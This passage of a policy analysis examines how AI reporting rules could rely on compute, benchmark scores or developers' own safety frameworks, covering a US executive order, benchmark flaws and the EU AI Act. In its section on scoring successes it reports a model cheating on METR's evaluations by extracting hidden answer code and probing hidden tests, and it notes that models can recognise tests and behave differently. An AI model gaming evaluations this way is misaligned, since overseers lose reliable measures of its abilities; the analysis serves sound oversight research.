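Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from a large table of results, so it can compare models that developers tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

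The scores below, for leading models at four dates, come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship.

| Model | Release | Index score | Reportable at 150? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Yes, exactly at the cutoff |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | Yes |

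None of these models would have been reportable before August 2025. If the clause had said "more than 150", GPT-5 would not have been reportable either. Nor would GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained with more compute than GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scores about 137 by a rough conversion from Ho and colleagues' scale.

By September 2026, the leading model was 17 points over the cutoff of 150. Epoch finds that the top score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so a developer on the same path about 14 months behind the leader would also have reached 150. A fixed index cutoff, like a fixed compute cutoff, therefore covers more developers over time, but it covers only those whose models can match GPT-5 on the benchmarks.

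The clause also has practical defects. Epoch revises its estimates, and o1's score is 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. A similar revision could move an unchanged model from 149.8 to over 150. Federal rules on incorporating outside publications into regulations cover only the edition that the government approved, so BIS would have to freeze the index or amend its regulation whenever Epoch changed the index. Epoch also has to wait for benchmark results, which often aren't available until the model is on sale. BIS could avoid this delay by publishing frozen values of *a* and *D* and having each developer calculate *C* from its own results.

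None of this would make the index a good measure of any one danger. A simpler index might average ten benchmarks, one of which tests hacking. If a developer trained a model specially for hacking and raised its score on that benchmark from 30% to 90%, with no change on the other nine, the average would rise by only six points. Epoch's statistical method is more sophisticated than an average, but it still summarises each model in one number.

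OpenAI's judgements about GPT-5, which scored 150, show that a model's score can correspond to one danger and not another. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI treated its reasoning version as highly capable in biology and chemistry, but the company did not treat any model as highly capable in cyberattacks until GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

### The levels developers set for themselves

OpenAI made those judgements under its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares the main capability levels for weapons and cyber in the 2025 editions.

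| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous new ones | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm |
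| Anthropic | First level: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Next level: substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | No formal level |

These descriptions match governments' concerns better than a benchmark average does, but they are much less exact. Two careful testers could disagree about whether a target is "reasonably" well defended. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its second level now concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the second level.

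BIS could require a report whenever a model reached a dangerous level in its developer's own framework. The companies already do the testing, so this would add little work. But Anthropic had no formal cyber level in 2025, so it would have had no cyber trigger. Any company could also postpone its reports by rewriting its definitions, and a start-up without a framework would never have to report.

The wording of such a rule could also affect how much notice officials get before a model is released. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. Officials would have had two days' notice before that release if developers had to report a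 confirmed level, and 27 days' notice if they had to report a level they could not rule out.

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below its formal level for a similar reason. Its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the formal level. A reporting rule could use such an alert threshold as its trigger.

### Executive Order 14409

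The United States now has its own performance-based threshold, though it doesn't create a duty to report. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government systems, decides after consulting other officials.

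The order provides for a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also help the government choose those partners. The order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

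The order contains no compute figure, so a small model with strong hacking skills could qualify. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help make a biological weapon. The order leaves the score, the amount of elicitation and the treatment of borderline models to the classified process.

The final version is more definite about timing. It gives the government 30 days, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts, and A&O Shearman call this the most significant change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify risks, that developers may decline to take part, and that the agencies may define covered models too narrowly. Congress could prevent developers from opting out by making testing compulsory.

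**Who decides.** The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Involving the NSA makes sense because it has expertise in breaking into computers and in preventing break-ins. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same director sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They have secure premises and existing contracts with the Defense Department, and their funding doesn't come from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

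Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues that only the second step is voluntary. He wrote on X that the NSA makes the designation "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right that designation isn't voluntary for a model already on sale, because the NSA can test it like any other customer. The agency would find it harder to test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. The order attaches no legal duty to the designation, but a customer, an insurer or another agency might still act on it.

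Reactions differ on whether so much discretion is acceptable. IAPS welcomed the order as a foundation for government to work with industry on AI's security risks. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises it for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. BIS sought public comment on its 2024 proposal, so companies could at least argue about the cutoff before it applied to them.

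### A threshold that developers cannot see

The White House announced in early August that the framework was ready but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By early September, the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

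De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. The order allows developers to ask, which helps a large company with regular contacts in government, but a small one may not realise that it is close enough to the threshold to need to ask. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent from the early previews of the framework.

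Some secrecy is necessary because a model that has trained on a test's questions can score well without having the underlying skill. Scale keeps DualChem's questions away from models for this reason. The NSA's test tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the agency knows how to exploit. But the agency could still disclose the type of ability it tests and the general level of ability that makes a model covered. For example, it could announce that it covers models able to break into a well-defended network without human help, while keeping the test networks and methods secret.

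De Mooy proposes using a public threshold, based on either compute or capability, to screen models before the classified tests. Officials would publish the threshold and update it, so developers above it would know to expect a review. The classified tests would then determine which models are covered. She bases the proposal on export control, under which the government has published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

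The comparison with encryption works better for compute than for capability. A manufacturer chooses the length of an encryption key and knows it from the design, much as a developer can calculate training compute. But nobody can determine a model's hacking ability from its design, and developers could train models to do badly on a public test of it. Honest developers could still get a rough estimate of their models' ability from a public screen. Since the classified tests would follow, the screen's cutoff could be low enough to allow for some error.

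### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than the new framework to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

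Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws, and called the problem narrow. Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the directive came three days after Fable 5's launch. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

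Anthropic was not the only company affected. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval by the end of June. A company that has seen this happen may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

The episode is a strong argument for testing models with their safeguards removed. If a trigger depends on what a model does with its safeguards in place, one new jailbreak can suddenly change the model's status after customers have come to rely on it. With a trigger based on underlying ability, officials learn about the model before launch and can examine its safeguards then. They should still consider the strength of those safeguards when deciding whether to restrict sales.

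### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It has already told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), and is considering making such reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

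Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. A duty to report such incidents would depend on what a model had done, regardless of its compute or test scores. It would need no benchmark and could reveal dangers that no test had covered. But developers would report only after something had gone wrong, whereas BIS wanted reports before training began.

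For now, AI companies' safety commitments are voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published documents that gave the task force power to enforce it. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed that the companies would form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments don't cover developers that did not sign, however capable their models are.

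## What goes wrong when performance is measured

A developer's estimate of training compute may be off by 30%. A test score can change by more than that with no change to the model, because it also depends on the software around the model, the scoring rules and the quality of the questions. These errors are a bigger problem for a legal cutoff, where a point or two can decide whether a company has to report, than for a researcher who wants to know roughly how fast models are improving.

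### The testing setup

Testing a model on a long task requires a harness, the program that presents each step, passes on the model's responses and controls what the model remembers. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a non-profit test maker called ARC Prize published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

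The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions to fit in the model's memory. The table gives four of the six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

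| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Within the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at low effort than with reasoning off, so a regulation that required "the highest setting" would not always get the highest score. The only sure way to find the highest score is to run every combination of harness and effort setting, and the twelve that ARC Prize lists cost about $360,000 in total.

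OpenAI had explained the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the session passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older record instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

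A legal cutoff of 80% would have required a report on Astra under one harness but not the other. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but breaking into a network also takes many steps, and a model that keeps losing its plans will be bad at it. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. A reporting rule should use the higher score, since an attacker has no reason to choose the worse setup.

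Each filing would also have to name the harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. An official comparing two companies' reports could easily make the same mistake.

### What counts as a success

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. In others, it slipped programs into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

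METR calculated the result in three ways. The last column applies an invented cutoff of 40 hours, a working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Reportable at 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

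Discarding the attempts gives such a wide range because it leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which reveal the most about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

How to score cheating depends on which danger the test is meant to measure. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can program, so it should fail. But finding a hole in the test environment takes some hacking skill, and a rule about cyberattacks should give some credit for that. Drafters would have to decide in advance how to score cheating on each test. They would also have to set the exact instructions, because METR believes that the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats.

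Even without a dispute about cheating, the ranges can be wide. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a reporting cutoff had fallen within that range, the estimate would not have clearly shown whether the model was above or below it.

### Errors and leaks in the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. In each task, the model has to fix a fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each task. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports auditing 138 tasks that one of its models had not consistently solved and finding serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required some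 detail of the original repair. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description.

Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%. A model might be able to reach a legal cutoff of 85% only by having seen the answers, even though the cutoff would look hard but achievable.

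Many models had already seen some of the tasks, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release history. Flawed tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

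OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. An automated review with a human check found 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

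If 30% of the tasks are broken, a perfect score on the sound ones is only 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have passed some with incomplete repairs, because some of the hidden tests check so little, and it may have copied other answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took answers from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If BIS had followed OpenAI's first recommendation and written SWE-bench Pro into a regulation, it would soon have had to amend the regulation again.

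Correcting a test causes a separate legal problem. In May 2026, the page for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the collection, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed much the same, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

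Researchers mostly care about how models rank, so the correction mattered little to them. But a fixed cutoff depends on the score itself, and a correction can push a model over it months after release. A rule that used such a test would have to count the reporting deadline from the day of the correction. Otherwise a developer could be in breach before it knew the score had changed.

### Tests that run out

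Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was a useful test for about 14 months. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, though *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for the leading model that month and zero for most others. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra then solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

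A saturated test can still show that a model scores above a 50% cutoff, but it can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the cutoff from one far above it, so officials can't use it to decide which of the reported models to examine first. The speed of improvement also makes rulemaking difficult. If an agency had taken a year to adopt a cutoff on Tier 4, it would have chosen the figure when the best models solved almost none of the problems and begun enforcing it when they solved nearly all of them.

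Models also reach the maximum score on some tests of a danger sooner than on others. The programmer Simon Willison lists Astra's results on two tests of hacking skill: 100% on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Sol got 30.3%. A 50% cutoff would make both models reportable on ExploitBench and neither on ExploitGym. Because Astra already has the maximum score on ExploitBench, that test couldn't measure how much better a later model might be at hacking.

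Epoch AI has tried to make a longer-lasting test from unsolved problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of them, according to the test's results page (Epoch AI, 2026). Those solutions will eventually enter later models' training data. Epoch can drop the solved problems and compare models on the rest, but the test gets shorter each time.

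### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a test network, the tester knows it has that ability, provided that the answer had not leaked and the scoring was sound. But a failure does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better prompts, more time or another tool. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and asks developers to publish the test conditions with the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that without those conditions, a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a testing configuration.

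Access to a single tool can determine whether a model solves a problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs of several models on the easier tiers. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, probably, Epoch thinks, because it was the only one that could search the web. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one problem that other runs had not. Testers who repeat a weak setup can therefore wrongly conclude that they have found a model's limit.

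A model's measured performance also depends on how much the tester spends. On the Erdős problems, each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and Astra solved three more. Each solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384, so Astra could hardly have found them within the standard budget. Similarly, a hacking test with a $300 limit might clear a model that a criminal gang could use successfully for $400.

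Developers are vague about how much effort they expect from an attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies on this. One policy that scored 75% directs testers to account for the resources of realistic attackers, and lists methods such as further training and teams of models working together. It does not specify those resources or how much compute to use for further training.

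Models can also recognise some tests and may behave differently in them than in ordinary use.

### Changes after the test

A test covers one version of a model in one setting, and developers and customers keep changing both. Changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC games without further training, and OpenAI offers both settings to every programmer who uses its current interface. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen warns that a model that looks unremarkable in isolated tests could become a powerful cyber tool once somebody connects it to real networks and lets it act on its own. He wants the government to review the whole system, including its data and software.

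A small improvement can push a model over a performance threshold. The model from earlier, whose attacks work in 2% of attempts, has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It would be exempt from a rule that applies when that chance exceeds 50%. If a customer then trains it further on examples of successful attacks and the success rate rises to 7%, the chance becomes 1 − 0.93^10, or 52%. The developer's test was accurate when it was done, but the customer's version is over the threshold.

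A developer that runs the model on its own machines can watch for this and test again, but one that has published the weights may never learn of the change. Most customers are building something like a customer-service assistant, so it would be unreasonable to make all of them test every modification. The original developer could instead test the model with the tools customers are likely to add, and a rule could require a new test from anyone who trains a model specifically for one of the dangerous tasks on the agency's list.

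### From a test score to real harm

Leading models outperform experts on written biology tests, including tests on planning experiments and working out why they failed. These tests don't measure whether the models help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of that question so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models, and those without could still use the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

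In a trial of this size, those percentages come to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but it doesn't rule one out. The difference of −1.4 percentage points has a 95% margin of about 7.5 points either way, by a rough calculation, so the models could have raised the completion rate by as much as 6 points, nearly doubling it. Newer models might also help more than those of mid-2025, and people with some training might benefit more than novices did.

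The result is still a reason for caution about cutoffs based on written biology tests. A developer could have had to report a model because it gave expert-level answers, even though novices got no measurable benefit from it in the laboratory. Written tests don't measure whether a beginner knows what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and has the manual skill to carry out a good one. Officials would have to ask about these things after receiving the report.

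The gap is probably smaller for cyberattacks. A model that breaks into a realistic test network has already done much of what a criminal would want it to do. But real networks have staff who watch for intruders, so a test without them will overstate the danger.

### Developers testing themselves

In its article on the ARC games, OpenAI argues for the setup in which its model scores higher. Its case is reasonable, because the settings match those in its own products. But the company was also trying to look good, and a reporting rule would instead give developers a reason to want low scores. A developer that preferred not to report could use the Standard harness, truthfully describe it as neutral between companies, and file the lower score. Koessler and colleagues worry that risk thresholds will tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates of risk, and companies would face the same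 temptation with test scores.

A developer can report a score below the cutoff without falsifying anything. Suppose a model's true score is 52%, the cutoff is 50%, and each test has a 95% margin of error of 5 points. One test has about a 22% chance of producing a score below 50%. If the developer runs three tests with different questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance that it falls below the cutoff rises to 52%. The rule should therefore require developers to report the results of every test, including any they abandoned halfway. If the three tests are equally long and the developer has to average them, the margin of error falls to about 3 points and the developer can no longer benefit from choosing the lowest score.

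Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access and information. METR could examine GPT-5.6 Sol well because OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. A rule that relied on outside testers would have to guarantee their access and their right to report to the government, and ideally someone other than the developer would pay them.

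### Remedies and what they cost

The least burdensome remedy is to set the cutoff somewhat below the score that causes concern. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose by about 7 points a month. Lowering the cutoff by 5 points on a test like that would require the leading developer to report about three weeks sooner, but it would also lead to a few unnecessary reports.

A fixed elicitation budget gives developers a clear point to stop, but it misses capabilities that more spending would reveal. Epoch's standard run on the Erdős problems cost about $20,000 and found two solutions. The five solutions that Astra eventually found took over $220,000. An agency could not demand that much spending for every model, but it could set a modest budget for all models and spend more on the few that come close to the threshold. The budget would need regular revision because the same money buys more computing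 each year.

Retesting deals with changes after release, but some developers update their models every few weeks, and running the full test each time would be too expensive. A developer could instead run a small sample of the test after each update, and the full test only if the score jumps. A sample of 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it would catch a large jump but miss a gradual rise. To catch a gradual rise, the developer would still need to run the full test at fixed intervals.

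Keeping questions secret, as Scale AI does with DualChem, prevents leaks. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes. Epoch keeps all but 12 of its FrontierMath problems private, and many of the errors remained until the 2026 review. A developer also can't check its own position against a secret test, a complaint already made about the NSA's classified one.

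Secret question sets tend to be small because good questions are expensive, and small sets give noisy scores. GPT-5 Pro once set a record of 13% on Tier 4 by solving one more problem than its rival, a lead that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls statistically insignificant. Small sets also make leaks hard to detect. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems, even this 30-point gap was not statistically significant.

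### A score of 48% against a cutoff of 50%

Suppose a rule requires a report from any developer whose model can complete at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A company runs 384 tasks, and its model completes 184, or 48%. The 95% margin of error is 5 points, so the model's true rate is probably between 43% and 53%. If all rates in that region seemed equally likely to the company before the test, there is about a 22% chance that the true rate is 50% or higher.

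Read literally, the rule exempts the company. It would also exempt half of all models whose true rate is exactly 50%. If the reporting threshold were 45%, only about one in 40 of those models would be exempt, and this company would have to report.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a report. Assume that one in ten models over the cutoff is dangerous and that none below it are. The chance that this model is dangerous is 22% × 10%, or 2.2%. In the earlier example, a report was worth requiring if the chance of danger was above 0.5% and the report cost $50,000, or above 5% if it cost $500,000. The company should therefore report if BIS's estimate of the burden was about right. If the trade associations' complaints justify a figure ten times higher, a short notice with the score and test conditions would be more sensible than the full set of answers.

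The 5-point margin accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. If a tenth of the tasks are broken and impossible to pass, the model completed 184 of the 346 sound ones, or 53%, which is over the cutoff. If instead a tenth had leaked and the model passed all of them, it completed 146 of the other 346, or 42%. Running about 2,400 tasks would cut the margin to 2 points but would not correct either error.

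The company would do better to start with the 200 tasks that its model failed and check whether the tests were fair, whether the harness kept the model's notes, and whether the budget ran out too soon. It should also look for copied answers among the 184 successes. If the score is still between 45% and 55% after these checks, officials should have the model's notice on file and test the model themselves on new tasks before they consider restricting it.

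## Triggers that combine compute, performance and company size

Training compute can be measured earlier than test scores, but it is a less precise guide to a model's danger. Lawmakers in the European Union, several US states and Congress have combined such measures, often adding the developer's revenue or spending. Whether a combination works better than a single measure depends on how the rule combines them.

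### Four ways to join two measures

Suppose developers release 1,020 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold covers 10 of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones. A capability test would flag 16 of the dangerous models and 50 of the harmless ones if every developer ran it. The table shows the results of combining the two in one rule, assuming their errors are independent.

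| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered (of 1,000) | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 10 | 40 | None |
| Test alone | 16 | 50 | 1,020 |
| Either is enough | 18 | 88 | 970 |
| Both are required | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Compute screen, then a test | 10 report, 8 face further duties | 40 report, 2 face further duties | 50 |
| Compute, with a right of rebuttal | 9 | 10 | Up to 50 |

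If either measure is enough to require a report, the rule misses only two dangerous models, but it covers more harmless ones than either measure would alone. It also requires testing every model below the compute cutoff, which costs $97 million at the earlier figure of $100,000 per thorough test. The 56 additional reports cost another $2.8 million at $50,000 each. The rule finds eight more dangerous models than compute alone, so each additional one costs about $12.5 million to find, somewhat more than the $10 million that the earlier example assumed such a report was worth. If cheap public benchmarks could excuse 95% of the models from the thorough test without excusing a dangerous one, that cost would fall below $1 million per model found.

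A rule that requires both measures misses 12 of the 20 dangerous models, which is poor for a reporting duty. But eight of the ten models it covers are dangerous, which might be accurate enough for a licence requirement.

A compute screen followed by a test ends with the same ten models, but officials first learn about all 50 models over the cutoff, including the two dangerous ones that the test misses. BIS's 2024 proposal put the screen in its regulatory text and the double requirement in its preamble.

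With a right of rebuttal, a developer whose model exceeds the compute cutoff is presumed to have to report, but may submit evidence to the contrary. The last row of the table assumes that the developers of 30 harmless models and one dangerous model persuade the agency. This removes most of the unnecessary coverage, and the developers seeking an exemption pay for the evidence. The ten dangerous models below the cutoff remain uncovered.

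The "either" rule looks better than it is if we assume that the compute cutoff and the test make mistakes independently. A small firm with a distilled model may use little compute and also test the model badly. If the four dangerous models that the test misses are all below the compute cutoff too, the "either" rule finds 16 dangerous models, the same number as the test alone.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules for which models count as "covered foundation models", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to those models before release. The agency would then have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to test them for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with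 chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. The quality of the Commerce Department's rules would matter a great deal, because the NSA would not test any model they left out.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act is the main working example of a presumption. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls "high-impact capabilities". The Act sets no passing score for this performance standard, but under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet it once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

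The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the cutoff or learning that it will. The notification may include arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite the compute. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the class.

This partly solves the timing problem, because the notice depends on something the developer can calculate in advance, and performance is considered afterwards. But the developer submits its arguments with the notice, so if it notifies the Commission before training ends, it has no final scores and can argue only from forecasts or its earlier models.

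The comparison with the most advanced models also makes the presumption easier to rebut over time. A developer that trains an ordinary model with 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 can point out that the model is far behind GPT-6 Astra. In 2023, a model trained with that much compute would have been among the leaders. As the frontier advances, the standard frees developers who are behind it from their duties, which reduces unnecessary coverage. But a model can still help with an attack just as much after a competitor releases a better one, so a regulator worried about misuse would also want a threshold based on a fixed level of ability.

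The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text and images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
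- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access, and its number of registered end users.

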